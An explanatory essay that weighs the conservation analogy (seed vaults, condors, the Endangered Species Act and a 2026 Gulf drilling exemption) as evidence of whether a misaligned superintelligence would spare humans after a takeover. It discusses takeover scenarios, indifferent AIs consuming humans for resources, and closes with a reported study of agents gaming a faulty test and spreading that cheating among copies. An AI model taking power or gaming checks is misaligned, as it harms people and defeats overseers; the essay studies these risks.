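# Differences between human conservation of species and a superintelligence's treatment of humans

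## The argument from conservation and what it assumes

Conservation is the work of keeping species and ecosystems from disappearing. Most of it happens in the wild, through parks, reserves and limits on hunting and fishing. The rest, called ex situ conservation, involves keeping organisms, seeds or cells alive or stored outside their natural habitat. People do this for thousands of species that they could let die out.

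A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every task, including planning and technology. In debates about AI, some people cite the conservation precedent, the record of humans preserving species, as evidence about how a superintelligence would treat humans. They reason that it would relate to humans roughly as humans relate to condors or wild wheat, and that since humans take some trouble to keep those species, it would take some trouble to keep humans. The strength of this evidence depends on why humans preserve species and whether the same causes would be at work when a superintelligence decides about humans.

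The forecast matters mostly if a misaligned AI takes over. A misaligned AI has aims that differ from what its developers intended, and a takeover is an outcome in which misaligned AI holds effectively all power over what happens on Earth. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, uses "takeover" in nearly this sense in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, but he excludes power that AIs get by trading with humans and largely keeping their side of the deals. If developers manage to build a superintelligence that wants what they want it to want, we can predict that humans will survive without relying on the example of the condor. After a takeover, whether humans survive depends on what the AI prefers, and there are few observed cases of a much stronger party having that sort of choice.

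### What people keep, and how

The best-known seed bank is the Svalbard Global Seed Vault, which opened in 2008 on a Norwegian archipelago in the Arctic. It stores duplicates of seeds held by genebanks, the institutions that keep seeds for breeding and research. The vault stores these duplicates free of charge to protect the world's future food supply, and they come from 6,536 species so far. Its 70th deposit, in June 2026, brought the collection to 1,401,285 seed samples, according to the Norwegian Ministry of Agriculture and Food's *Svalbard Global Seed Vault Crosses Major Milestone* (2026). By the end of 2025, 131 institutions had deposited seeds there. NordGen, the Nordic genebank, operates the vault with the Norwegian ministry and the Global Crop Diversity Trust, an international organisation.

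The pathologist Kurt Benirschke started a frozen zoo in San Diego in the 1970s. The San Diego Zoo Wildlife Alliance now runs it, storing living cell cultures, sperm, eggs and embryos from more than 10,000 individual animals in liquid nitrogen. For most of its history the collection served research, but the cells can also be used to produce animals. In 2020 scientists cloned a black-footed ferret from the cells of a female with no living descendants, which had been frozen in 1988 after her death.

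Captive breeding preserves the animals themselves. In 1987 the US Fish and Wildlife Service and its partners trapped the last wild California condor. The whole species then consisted of 27 birds in two Californian zoos. Keepers bred them, and releases began in 1992. There are now more than 500 condors, over half of them in the wild.

### The inference in steps

With its steps written out, the argument from these cases to human survival runs as follows.

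1. Humans care slightly about species much weaker than themselves.
2. Because they care, humans preserve some of these species when preserving them is cheap.
3. An AI trained on human data may likewise care slightly about humans.
4. Sparing humans would be cheap for a superintelligence.
5. So a superintelligence would spare humans.

"Slightly" here means that the preference is so weak that the agent acts on it only when it has to give up very little to do so. Much of the argument's appeal is that it doesn't require an AI that loves humanity.

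Steps 1 and 2 describe something people have done, though the word "some" in step 2 covers a wide range of cases. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff collects reference classes for the arrival of superhuman AI, or sets of past events it might plausibly belong with. One is the emergence of a species far more capable than the others. The measures for this class include the share of megafauna (large animals) that died out soon after humans reached them and the projected losses of mammals under human dominance. Estimates of the share of species lost over fifty years run from zero to 67 per cent, with a weighted average of 6.69 per cent and a weighted geometric mean, which is less affected by a few high values, of about half a per cent. Freitas-Groff concludes that the more weight one gives to the human effect on animals, the more one should worry about AI, but cautions against giving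 it too much, because species may die out from causes that have no counterpart with AI and an intelligent species may differ in kind from a machine.

The human record includes both the condor and the vanished megafauna, so citing only the condor selects the favorable part. A defender of the precedent can reply that mammoth hunters knew nothing of extinction and had little to spare, whereas a superintelligence would be very rich and would know exactly what it was ending. That is a fair reply, but it narrows the precedent from how humans treat weaker species to how rich, well-informed humans treat the species they have come to care about, which is a smaller and more favorable sample.

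The argument depends mostly on step 3. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong, offers a reason to believe it. Developers first train language models on an enormous body of human writing, then try to give them good values. The essay suggests that the training on human writing, or even a weakly successful attempt to give an AI good values, might leave it about as attached to humanity as humans would be to an existing civilisation of intelligent octopuses. Humans presumably wouldn't let such a civilisation go extinct. Nobody has met such octopuses, so the comparison relies on what people think they would do.

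Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute think step 3 is probably false. In *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they respond to the hope that AIs will preserve humans as conservationists preserve species by arguing that an AI will most likely end up with strange desires of its own. The human wish to preserve nature seems to them to be another accident of human history. They give a mechanism for this in *Human Values Are Contingent*, where they argue that a human brain can reuse its own machinery to predict another human, which made empathy easy for natural selection to produce. Gradient descent, which adjusts an AI's internal numbers step by step to reduce its errors, doesn't start from a humanlike brain, so it can't take this shortcut. They also don't expect an AI to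 develop a little affection for every idea it reads about. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* they guess that this habit is a human quirk, perhaps connected with peer pressure and a tribal past, and add that an AI that did want to preserve humans might want to edit them first.

The point about empathy rules out one way of reaching step 3, but not the one the octopus comparison relies on. A system might still acquire some regard for humans by imitating people who have it, or because its developers rewarded considerate behaviour. Nobody has been able to observe whether such regard would last in a far more capable system.

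Step 4 is less contested, at least among people who have tried to quantify it. Greenblatt estimates that sparing humans would take well under a billionth of the resources that AIs could eventually reach. But this matters only if step 3 holds. Soares's essay *But why would the AI kill us?* considers an AI that is completely indifferent to humans. Such an AI has no reason to compare the energy in Earth's living things with the much greater energy in the sun, since it can take both. It has reason to take the energy in living things as long as they contain more than extraction uses, which they do. An AI that doesn't value humans at all would not give up even a tiny share of its resources to keep them alive. Soares grants that caring can make a difference, since horses outlived their economic use because some people like them. But he thinks that getting an AI to care even a tiny bit, in a way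 that survives growth in its abilities, is almost as hard as the whole problem of aligning it.

Even if steps 1 to 4 are all true, step 5 also requires, among other things, that slight care lead the AI to give humans resources. The LessWrong discussion *I think there's a fallacy in going from "slight caring"* concerns the inference from slight care to a slight percentage of resources, and the disagreement is over what "slight" measures. An agent that cares by share will give up a fixed fraction of its resources for something, however much it has, while an agent that cares by amount gives the thing a fixed absolute value and drops it once the same resources could produce something it values more. An AI of the second sort might prefer a world with humans in it and still give them up for an extra galaxy.

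Conservation can also succeed at preserving a species even when most of its members are lost. The condor programme succeeded although the species had shrunk to 27 birds, and a seed vault succeeds if a few hundred seeds of a variety can still sprout. By that standard, a superintelligence that kept a small breeding group of humans, or a freezer of human cells, would have followed the conservation precedent. People who hope that AI will "keep us around" mean individual people rather than the species.

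### Christiano's version

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, made a quantitative version of the argument in comments on Soares's essays. He defines kindness as giving some share of one's resources to helping existing weaker agents get what they want, which Soares calls pseudokindness. Christiano thinks it is safe to say that humans together would give much more than a millionth of their resources to protecting the preferences of whatever weak agents exist, with only a small part of that going to cows. He guesses that human survival would take between a billionth and a trillionth of an AI's resources.

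In the discussion under *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano puts a trillionth of humanity's resources at about $100 a year. He points out that societies would spend far more than that on many aims, including preserving the environment, helping aliens, treating fictional characters well, and respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. By the same arithmetic, a millionth is about $100 million a year, so an AI could be a million times less kind than humans and still spend a trillionth.

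Christiano objects to Soares and Yudkowsky's confidence. Anyone who is almost certain that a misaligned AI will use humans for raw material must be almost certain that its kindness falls below a trillionth. Yet humans, the only highly intelligent agents anyone has observed, have kindness above a millionth. Suppose a traveller lands on an unknown island, and the first animal she catches weighs a kilogram. She has learned very little about the island's animals, but she would be rash to bet ten to one that the next will weigh less than a milligram unless she had a good reason, such as having set the second trap for insects. Christiano thinks Soares and Yudkowsky are making a similar bet without a good enough reason. He thinks the chance that an AI would care a little could be as low as 50 per cent, but not as low as 10.

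Philosophers are wary of generalising from one instance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) reports two situations in which some of them allow it. Nancy Cartwright accepts a single careful experiment if the experimenter controls the materials well and has secure background knowledge, and W. V. Quine accepts a single instance of a natural kind, as when one sample of a metal stands in for the rest. Humans and AIs fit neither description. Human evolution was not a controlled experiment, and the dispute is about whether "intelligent agent" is a kind whose members share their attitudes to the weak. This objection would be close to fatal if Christiano were arguing that AIs will be kind, but his conclusion is much weaker and so needs less support.

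Critics also object that proponents of the argument chose conservation as a trait of intelligent species after looking at humans. They could have chosen many other human peculiarities, such as laughing, keeping pets or burying the dead with objects. Humans are the only intelligent species on record, so any trait chosen this way will appear in every known case, which is no reason to expect it in a machine.

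Christiano replies to such doubts that the human example doesn't stand alone. He says that preferences form messily, and that there are many plausible ways for a mind to end up caring a little about the civilisation that created it and that it has dealt with. He knows of no plausible model of AI psychology that would justify confidence that it wouldn't care, and no concrete example of an intelligent system that robustly doesn't. People also have a reason to ask about this trait in particular, since their lives may depend on whether a superintelligence would care about the weak. They didn't choose it by searching through human traits.

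The objection still has some force against loose descriptions of the trait. Soares himself thinks it moderately likely that an AI would fit the broad description "cares about something to do with humans." The description "helps existing humans get what they want" is narrower, and conservation is uneven evidence for it. Storing wheat seeds in a vault or freezing ferret cells doesn't help any existing organism get what it wants, and much of what people do for endangered species likewise isn't kindness in Christiano's sense.

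Christiano still thinks an AI takeover would have about an even chance of killing billions of people. He thinks the most likely cause is war between powerful AIs, in which a few days' advantage could decide who gets what and no side could risk being considerate. Weaker AIs might also kill many people while taking over. And because sparing humans would take so few resources, a slight dislike of humans would decide the outcome as surely as a slight liking.

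### How to test an analogy

The argument from conservation is an argument from analogy. In the 1960s, the philosopher of science Mary Hesse developed a useful method for analyzing such arguments. She puts the familiar case, the source, in one column and the case one wants to know about, the target, in another. The rows show similarities and differences between the cases, and the columns show what causes what within each. The known similarities make up the positive analogy and the known differences the negative analogy. The neutral analogy consists of features of the source for which nobody yet knows whether the target has a counterpart. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hesse took the terms positive, negative and neutral analogy from John Maynard Keynes.

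| | Source: humans and other species | Target: a superintelligence and humans |
|---|---|---|
| Positive analogy | One party is far more capable than the other | The same |
| Positive analogy | Preserving the weaker party can cost little | The same, if step 4 is right |
| Negative analogy | Many people and institutions decide, under law and public pressure | A single agent may decide, with no law above it |
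| Negative analogy | The weaker party can't object or bargain | Humans can do both |
| Neutral analogy | The stronger party cares slightly | Unknown |
| Conclusion | Humans preserve some species | The AI spares humans? |

Counting the rows and siding with the longer list doesn't work, because a similarity can be real but irrelevant to the conclusion. Swans of the same colour and line segments of the same length share a logical structure, since "has the same colour as" and "is as long as" obey the same formal rules. Yet nobody expects equal line segments to flock together because swans of one colour do.

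Hesse therefore required that the similarities include observable ones, that the relations down each column be causal, and that the target not be known to lack any essential property or cause found in the source. Physicists once modelled heat as a flowing fluid, and the comparison was fruitful until they discovered that heat, unlike a fluid, isn't conserved. Since conservation was central to the theory of fluid flow, Hesse held that the analogy had to be abandoned. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls her last requirement too strict, because what counts as essential depends on the conclusion one wants to draw. The philosopher Paul Bartha revises it by first stating exactly what connects the known features to the outcome in the source, and only then asking whether the target lacks anything that connection requires.

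A difference between two cases is relevant if it affects a cause of the outcome being predicted. Condors have feathers and humans don't, but this doesn't affect whether either is preserved. The government agency behind the condor programme may matter a great deal, depending on what it did. If the law forced reluctant people to act, then the absence of any law over a superintelligence removes a cause of preservation. If the law only wrote down what nearly everyone already wanted, its absence matters less, and we have to ask why they wanted it.

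A relevant difference between two cases can also strengthen the conclusion of an analogy. Some scientists have taken the microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes as a hint that simple life might exist on Mars, which is also bitterly cold. Mars was warmer some 3.5 billion years ago, and so less like Antarctica than it is today, yet ancient Mars is the better candidate for life because cold makes it harder for life to survive. Similarly, some differences between humans and condors may count in humans' favour, but identifying them requires asking how each feature affected the condor's case.

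Several differences between the two cases plausibly pass the test. Species survive through laws, campaigners and many independent actors, any of whom may save what others neglect, while after a takeover a single agent might decide. Much conservation serves human uses and tastes, which a superintelligence need not share. Humans, unlike the organisms in the vaults and breeding pens, can object to how they are kept. They can also bargain and resist, which might earn them better terms or mark them as a threat. The resources required differ enormously, both in absolute terms and as a share of what the stronger party owns. Even if preserving humans took only a very small share of an agent's resources, the agent may or may not choose to use them that way.

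## How laws, campaigners and many independent actors produce conservation

The Endangered Species Act of 1973, the main American law for protecting species at risk of extinction, gives private citizens unusual power. Anyone may ask the government to protect a species, sue if officials refuse or delay, and later sue over a dam or an oil field that endangers it. Nobody could sue a superintelligence that held effectively all power on Earth. It therefore matters how much past conservation we owe to people who wanted to preserve something, and how much to people whom a court compelled.

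### One whale and the Endangered Species Act

Rice's whale lives only in the Gulf of Mexico. Government biologists think about 50 remain, according to Brown (2026) in the Associated Press report *Panel last convened during Timber Wars exempts Gulf oil drilling*. The whale's protection began when a researcher noticed a photograph of one. That photograph led to 56 years of scientific work, according to Hauserman in *As a kid, he came face to face*. For most of that time, scientists thought the animals were a small population of Bryde's whale, which lives in warm seas around the world. They described Rice's whale as a separate species only in 2021.

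Next, someone has to ask for a listing, which puts a species on the government's list of endangered and threatened species. Officials can do this themselves, but any person or group can also petition for it. In 2014 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, petitioned the National Marine Fisheries Service to list the whale. That agency is responsible for most sea life, while the Fish and Wildlife Service handles land and freshwater species. The responsible agency must decide on biological grounds alone, without considering what protection would cost. The Act therefore differs from the argument from conservation, in which the strong protect the weak only when doing so requires little sacrifice.

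The Act's deadlines allow about two years between a petition and a final listing. The whale was not listed until 2019, more than four years after the petition. When an agency misses a deadline, citizens can sue, so outsiders can revive a stalled petition as well as file one. The judge normally orders the agency to decide by a certain date but leaves the decision itself to the agency.

At times the list grows only because of court orders. The Fish and Wildlife Service had listed only three species in President Trump's second term by November 2026, each because a court required it, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Alleged Trump Policy Against Protecting Wildlife Under Endangered Species Act* (2026). The average since 1973 is 34 a year. The Center is a campaign group and was suing the agency over this issue, but listings are public and easy to count. Officials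 proposed protecting the alligator snapping turtle in November 2021, and the final decision was still overdue five years later. Lawsuits can also remove protection. Law360's *Texas Judge OKs Deal Cutting Lizard's ESA Listing* reports that Texas challenged the listing of the dunes sagebrush lizard, and a federal judge there approved a settlement in which the agency agreed to scrap the listing.

Once a species is listed, federal agencies must make sure that whatever they fund, permit or carry out is not likely to jeopardise its existence. They consult the wildlife officials, who give their conclusions in a biological opinion. In it, the officials may set conditions under which they allow limited "take", the Act's word for harassing, harming, killing or capturing protected animals.

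This stage took a long time for the whale. Noe, Petersen and colleagues (2026) give the history in *Federal Court Dismisses Challenge to Key ESA Decision for Oil and Gas*, from the viewpoint of lawyers who advise the industry. In 2020 the fisheries agency issued an opinion that oil and gas activity in the Gulf would jeopardise the whale, and it imposed conditions to prevent the loss of the species. Environmental groups thought the opinion too weak and sued. In August 2024 a federal court in Maryland agreed with them, finding that the agency had underestimated the risk of another spill like the 2010 Deepwater Horizon blowout and had relied on assumptions about the whale's numbers that predated it. The court struck down the opinion but delayed the effect for some months so that the agency could write a new one. The agency issued the new opinion in May 2025, and the groups sued over that one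 the same day.

Outsiders have the least leverage at the recovery stage. Officials draw up a recovery plan, but Congress decides how much money to spend, and it gives some species far more than others. Citizens can donate their own money or lobby for a bigger budget, but they can't get a court to order one.

### Which species citizens choose

Critics of this system complain that campaigners waste the agency's time by petitioning for whatever species lives where they want to stop a development, while needier ones wait. Berry Brosi, a biologist at Emory University, and Eric Biber, a law professor at Berkeley, tested this complaint in a 2012 paper in *Science*.

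Brosi and Biber took 913 land and freshwater species added to the list since 1986 and separated those the agency chose on its own from those that citizens had petitioned for or sued over. They compared the two groups on the three parts of the recovery priority score that the agency gives each listed species: how threatened it is, whether it is a full species or a subspecies, and whether protecting it conflicts with economic development. They also checked the agency's threat ratings against a conservation group's and found no systematic difference.

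The citizens' species were more threatened than the agency's (P = 0.0005) and more often in conflict with development (P = 0.0012). These P values mean that chance alone would be unlikely to produce differences this large, but they don't measure the size of the gap. The difference in threat came mainly from species that had gone through litigation, which were more threatened than the others, while petitioned species were not significantly so. The pattern was reversed for conflict, where the difference came from petitioned species.

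As the critics said, campaigners seek protection for species that get in developers' way. But across the whole sample, species in conflict with development were more threatened than the others, so the critics were wrong to infer that they need protection less. This is what one would expect if development is a major cause of species decline. Brosi called the result "really interesting and surprising" in Emory University's *Democracy works for Endangered Species Act*.

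Brosi and Biber acknowledge that their comparison leaves out species that citizens petitioned for and the agency rejected, because only listed species have priority scores. If most of the rejected species were in good health, the citizens' judgement would look better than it is. But the agency eventually listed a higher share of petitioned species than of the candidates on its own waiting list, although the records differed too much for a statistical test. The data also can't show that any species would have died out without the citizens' involvement. An agency that expects campaigners to bring the contentious cases may leave those cases to them.

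There are two explanations of what the citizens contribute, and they have different implications for AI. The first is that they contribute information. *Officious Intermeddlers or Citizen Experts*, a law review article by Biber and Brosi, suggests that petitions gather knowledge scattered among many people. No single agency can watch the 100,000 or so species of plants and animals in North America, but a local botanist may know that a flower is disappearing from a particular valley. A superintelligence would hardly need this kind of help, because it would already know where the humans were.

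Citizens also contribute a willingness to fight, since campaigners sometimes want a conflict with a developer that officials have reasons to avoid. The figures on conflict suggest that this willingness is a good part of what citizens add. It is also the part that would be missing after a takeover, because nobody else could make the AI protect humans if it preferred not to.

### The snail darter

The best-known case under the Act concerned the snail darter, a fish about three inches long. The zoologist David Etnier found it in 1973 in the Little Tennessee River, where the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned power company, was building the Tellico Dam. The reservoir would submerge the shallow, fast-running stretches where the fish lived. A law student named Hiram Hill, his professor Zygmunt Plater and others petitioned for the fish to be listed under the Act, succeeded in 1975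 and sued to stop the dam.

By the time *TVA v. Hill* reached the Supreme Court, the dam was almost complete and Congress had spent more than $100 million on it. In June 1978 the Court ruled six to three that the work had to stop. The majority concluded that Congress had meant to halt extinctions whatever the cost.

Few of the legislators who voted for the Endangered Species Act would have given $100 million to save the snail darter. The House passed the final bill by 355 votes to 4, and its members were probably thinking of eagles and whales. They made a general promise when it seemed to require little sacrifice, and a law student later sued to enforce it. Some conservation happens this way, which makes people seem to care more about the particular species they preserve than they do.

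Later in 1978, Congress created the Endangered Species Committee, a panel of senior officials with power to exempt projects from the Act. It was nicknamed the "God Squad" because it can decide whether a species lives. In January 1979 the committee voted unanimously against exempting Tellico, because it judged the dam a poor investment even with most of the money already spent. Congress then exempted the dam in a clause attached to a spending bill, and TVA closed the gates that November.

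The snail darter survived anyway. During the dispute, biologists had moved some of the fish to other rivers, and they later found previously unknown populations. The Fish and Wildlife Service took the species off the list in 2022.

### The Gulf exemption of 2026

Brown recounts that the committee met only three times before 2026 and granted two exemptions. The first, in 1979, was for a dam in Wyoming that affected whooping cranes. The second, in 1992, allowed logging in Oregon forests where the northern spotted owl lives, though the request was later withdrawn. On 31 March 2026 the committee met for the first time in over thirty years and voted unanimously to exempt all oil and gas activity in the Gulf of Mexico. A year earlier, the fisheries agency had found that this activity was likely to harm several whale species, as well as sea turtles and sturgeon.

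Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had asked for the exemption on grounds of national security. The United States was at war with Iran, which was trying to block shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, and petrol had passed $4 a gallon. The Gulf of Mexico supplies almost 15 per cent of American crude oil. Hegseth's formal finding, summarised in the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Endangered Species Committee Exempts Oil and Gas Activities in the Gulf*, was mostly about lawsuits. He argued that a court might strike down the biological opinion again, which would halt drilling, and that this possibility made it hard for companies to plan. He conceded that no halt was under way, but thought the government should remove the threat before one happened.

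Earthjustice, an environmental law group that represents some of the opponents, responded in *‘Extinction Committee’ Allows Oil Drillers to Ignore Species Protections* that officials had not denied a single permit or rejected a development plan because of the Act. In its court complaint, it added that Gulf production was at record levels with the protections in place. Patrick Parenteau, an emeritus law professor in Vermont, told the Associated Press that Trump could become the first person to wipe out a species knowingly.

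If the critics are right about the permits, a protection can be removed even when it costs little. The officials had no wish to kill whales, but they removed the protection because it might one day become expensive for the industry. A superintelligence might regard humans in the same way, as needing few resources now but being a possible source of trouble later.

The vote is a test, though a complicated one, of what happens when few people decide. Six officials voted, all serving under a president who had made drilling a priority, but their votes may have counted for little. An exemption ordinarily requires an application, a comparison with the alternatives and measures to reduce the damage. The committee instead used a clause, never used before, that requires it to grant the exemption if the defense secretary finds it necessary for national security, so in effect one person's finding settled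 the matter. The committee took the view that the other requirements then no longer applied.

The 1979 panel was about as small but voted the other way, because its members weighed the costs and benefits of one dam and thought it a waste of money. When only a few people decide, the outcome depends on what they want and on which question the rules require them to answer, so the weaker party doesn't always lose.

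The whale kept some protection, partly because two laws cover it, and overlapping laws are harder to set aside than one. The committee's order, printed in the government's Federal Register (2026), frees agencies from the duty to consult and to avoid jeopardy, and lifts the ban on take for as long as the drilling programme lasts. It also directs that existing safeguards continue, including steps to keep ships from striking Rice's whales, though the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program doubts that anyone can still enforce them under the Act. The second law, the Marine Mammal Protection Act, has no committee that can grant a wholesale exemption, and Noe and colleagues warn oil companies that ignoring it could lead to court action against them.

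### Outsiders after the exemption

The exemption ended several of the outsiders' cases. In April a Louisiana judge, James Cain, withdrew his order that the fisheries agency redo its study of how oil and gas affect the whale (Bloomberg Law, *Judge Drops Order to Redo Whale Study After ‘God Squad’ Action*, 2026). In June the Maryland court dismissed the suit against the 2025 opinion as moot, meaning it had nothing left to decide. *Court dismisses lawsuit over Gulf oil and gas analysis* (Farah, 2026) quotes a disappointed lawyer for the environmental groups, who said they would keep fighting the exemption itself in Washington.

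Other opponents challenged the order directly in appeals courts in two parts of the country. The Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation's *Consolidation Order* (2026) sent those petitions to the Fifth Circuit, which the panel chose at random. In November a court dismissed a fourth suit over Gulf drilling, according to WORLD's *Court kills fourth lawsuit challenging Gulf oil drilling* (2026). That same week environmental groups filed a new suit over an August sale of drilling rights covering more than 81 million acres. The new suit relies partly on a different statute, the National Environmental Policy Act, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Third Gulf Oil Lease Sale Held Without Environmental Review* (2026).

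Meanwhile the administration was rewriting the rules that implement the Act. In July 2026 it finalised a narrower definition of "harm" that no longer includes habitat destruction. ABC News' *Trump administration rolls back a key protection for imperiled wildlife* (2026) describes this as a change in how agencies enforce the Act. In *Extinction Is Forever, Intentional or Not*, an article for NRDC, which opposes the change, Bittel (2026) writes that under the new definition a person who spears the last few fish in a pond still breaks the law, but a person who fills in the pond with a bulldozer does not. The Sierra Club and other groups sued to restore the old definition, which had stood for 50 years, according to Law360's *ESA 'Harm' Rollback Defies 50-Year Precedent, Groups Say*.

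A week after the "harm" rule, the Interior Department cancelled automatic protection for species it classes as threatened, one step below endangered (ABC News, *US cancels automatic protections for imperiled animals as critics warn of extinctions*, 2026). Further changes let officials consider non-environmental factors when they assess habitat (Stevenson, *Trump admin gives economic interests more sway over wildlife protections*, 2026).

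None of this required Congress to repeal anything. Courts may yet reverse some of it, but they can be slow, and a species of 50 animals may not survive many long delays. On 30 March, the day before the committee met, a federal judge struck down attempts from Trump's first term to weaken the Act's rules, more than five years after that term had ended.

The Gulf case is only one recent, vivid example, but it shows how legal protection depends on people who could remove it. The campaigners' power came from a statute, and the defense secretary cited their use of it as his reason for the exemption. The campaigners still have other statutes, other courts and elections. After a takeover, humans would have none of these unless the AI chose to leave them in place.

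### Conservation that no law required

Much preservation has happened without laws or campaigns. No law required Kurt Benirschke to start the San Diego frozen zoo. At the time, nobody could clone a mammal from frozen cells, and he had only a general sense that someone might find them useful. The cloned ferret exists because people kept the freezers running for decades with similar hopes.

The seed collection in Leningrad is a harsher example. The plant scientist Nikolai Vavilov had built up one of the largest stores of crop seeds in the world there, much of it edible. The secret police arrested him in 1940, and he died in prison in 1943. German forces besieged the city from September 1941 to January 1944, and hundreds of thousands of people starved. Vavilov's colleagues guarded the seeds throughout the siege, and several of them died of hunger, including Dmitri Ivanov, who looked after the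 rice. The Soviet state owned the institute, but regulations could do little to stop starving staff from eating seeds they had access to. The staff thought people would need the seeds to grow food after the war, and they cared about them intensely. A weak preference would not have kept them from eating the seeds through the first winter.

A single enthusiast has sometimes been enough to save a species. Père David's deer had died out in the wild long before 1865, when the French missionary Armand David saw a herd in the emperor's hunting park near Beijing. Floods and then hungry soldiers destroyed that herd around the end of the century. The Duke of Bedford, who liked deer and had the land for them, gathered the 18 he could find in European zoos and bred them on his estate at Woburn. Every Père David's deer alive today descends from those animals. American ranchers did something similar for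 the bison in the 1870s and 1880s, well before federal law protected the species, by catching calves while hide hunters were shooting the rest.

Unlike the defenders of Rice's whale, these keepers already controlled what they needed. Benirschke had a freezer and the duke had a park, and neither had to make anyone else stop doing anything. Rice's whale can survive in the Gulf only if other people slow their ships and prevent spills. Preservers mostly need the law when someone else profits from the destruction. But even the duke relied on property law to keep hungry people from eating his deer, as soldiers in China had eaten the emperor's.

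Nobody has a good estimate of how much conservation would remain without the law. Bittel notes that only 32 of the roughly 1,700 species listed since 1973 have gone extinct. Some of the others would have survived without help, but nobody can say how many. The collapse in new listings since 2025 shows how much the process depends on compulsion when officials are unwilling, but two years is too short a time to find out how many species will disappear as a result.

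Without conservation law, seed banks, frozen cell collections, zoo herds and private reserves would probably mostly continue, as would wild species in places that nobody wants for anything else. The losses would fall on species that stand in the way of something profitable. This estimate is generous because it assumes that the millions of people who wanted the law could still buy land, organise boycotts and shame companies. A takeover by a superintelligence would remove their power as well as the law's.

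All of this makes human survival a fair amount less likely than the conservation record first suggests, because law and campaigners produced most of the protections that required powerful people to give something up. This argument is weaker if the AI does care about humans. Humans need conservation laws partly because some people want to save the whale while others want the oil. An AI that held all the power and wanted humans to live would have no oil company to restrain. It would be in the duke's position, so the voluntary part of the record would be the right part to consult.

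That part is encouraging about whether a willing keeper can save a species, but less encouraging about the conditions in which the species is kept. The duke kept 18 deer in an English park, and a herd of their descendants did not return to the emperor's old hunting park until 1985.

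## What changes when a single agent decides

Many people could have rescued Père David's deer, and most did nothing. The deer survived because it took only one landowner with a park, the Duke of Bedford, to save them. With one AI holding all the power, no one else could save humans if it chose not to. How much this lowers humans' chance of survival, compared with a world of many powerful agents, depends on how few of those agents would be willing to keep humans alive and on whether the rest would let them.

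### One keeper or one destroyer

Suppose that N people could each save a species, and that each has the same small chance p of doing so. They decide independently and nobody hinders them. The chance that any one of them does nothing is 1 − p, and the chance that all of them do nothing is (1 − p)^N. So the chance that at least one acts is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If each person has a probability p = 0.001 of caring enough to save a species, the chance that at least one of N = 10,000 people will act is about 0.99995. On average, about ten of them care enough, and the species needs only one. If a single person drawn from the same population decides, the chance is 0.001, even though that person is on average as kind as the others. It takes 693 people to reach an even chance.

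This makes the conservation record weaker evidence of human feeling than it looks. We should expect even a mostly indifferent population with a few enthusiasts to rescue many species. Christiano's estimate of human kindness likewise describes humans as a group. A randomly chosen person given control of the planet might be much kinder than that, or not kind at all.

Now suppose that any one of N people can wipe the species out, and that each has a chance q of doing it. The species survives only if all N refrain, and the chance of that is (1 − q)^N. With q = 0.001 and N = 10,000, the chance of survival is about 0.00005. Rice's whale is closer to this case, because after the 2026 exemption it depends heavily on the restraint of every company that drills or runs ships in the Gulf.

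Most species fall somewhere in between, because keepers can sometimes defend what they keep. If r is the chance that a keeper's holding is safe from other people, p in the first formula becomes p times r. If one holding in ten is safe, the chance that the species survives among 10,000 people falls from near certainty to 63 per cent. If one in a hundred is safe, it falls to about 10 per cent. Having many deciders therefore helps the species only to the extent that something protects the few who care about it.

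The table gives the chance of survival when p and q are both 0.001.

| Who decides | One keeper can save the species | One destroyer can end it |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 independent actors | 0.99995 | 0.00005 |
| 5 independent actors | 0.005 | 0.995 |
| 1 actor | 0.001 | 0.999 |

The bottom right figure, which seems favorable to humans under a single AI, assumes that an actor who doesn't care either way will leave the species alone. Most people do treat most beetles this way. But if Soares is right about indifferent superintelligences, the AI destroys humans unless it cares about them. With p = 0.001, its q is then 0.999, and humans have one chance in a thousand of surviving in either column.

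### Copies and rivals

After a takeover there might be one AI system, many copies of one system, or several rival systems. Yudkowsky and Soares think it is hard to predict whether one AI would dominate. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, another page on their book's website, they treat copies that work toward the same end as parts of one AI. They add that rivals might merge their minds, or jointly build a single successor to pursue their combined goals.

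Ten thousand copies would count as ten thousand deciders only if they decided independently. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that they all decide alike and a 10 per cent chance that they decide independently. If each copy has a probability p = 0.001 of preserving humans, the chance that at least one does so is about 10 per cent, nearly all of it from the independent case. If they always decide alike, the chance is again 0.001.

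Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, tested how similarly copies of a model behave. They put four copies in a group and had each decide, without communicating, whether to take part in an activity. The group did best if about a third of its members took part. Each prompt also contained a long random identifier. When all four copies saw the same identifier, they made the same choice in 91 per cent of groups for OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and 88 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. If the copies had chosen independently, all four would be expected to agree in about 20 per cent of groups. The models behaved roughly as if they read the identifier as a number and took part if it fell in the lowest third of the range. Telling them to choose randomly and independently reduced the agreement but didn't remove it.

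When each copy had its own identifier, the groups did about as well as independent choosers. So copies can choose differently when the choice depends on something that differs between them. A copy's regard for humans, however, would come mostly from its training, which all the copies share. That regard might diverge later as the copies have different experiences, but it would start out the same.

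Copies also influence each other. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems in which one test was faulty. Correct code failed that test, so agents could pass it only by cheating, which the instructions forbade. When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated, compared with 94 per cent of those who saw that a teammate had cheated and that the automatic checker had accepted the work. Vaid then built networks of 256 copies of one OpenAI model, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. In these networks, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest.

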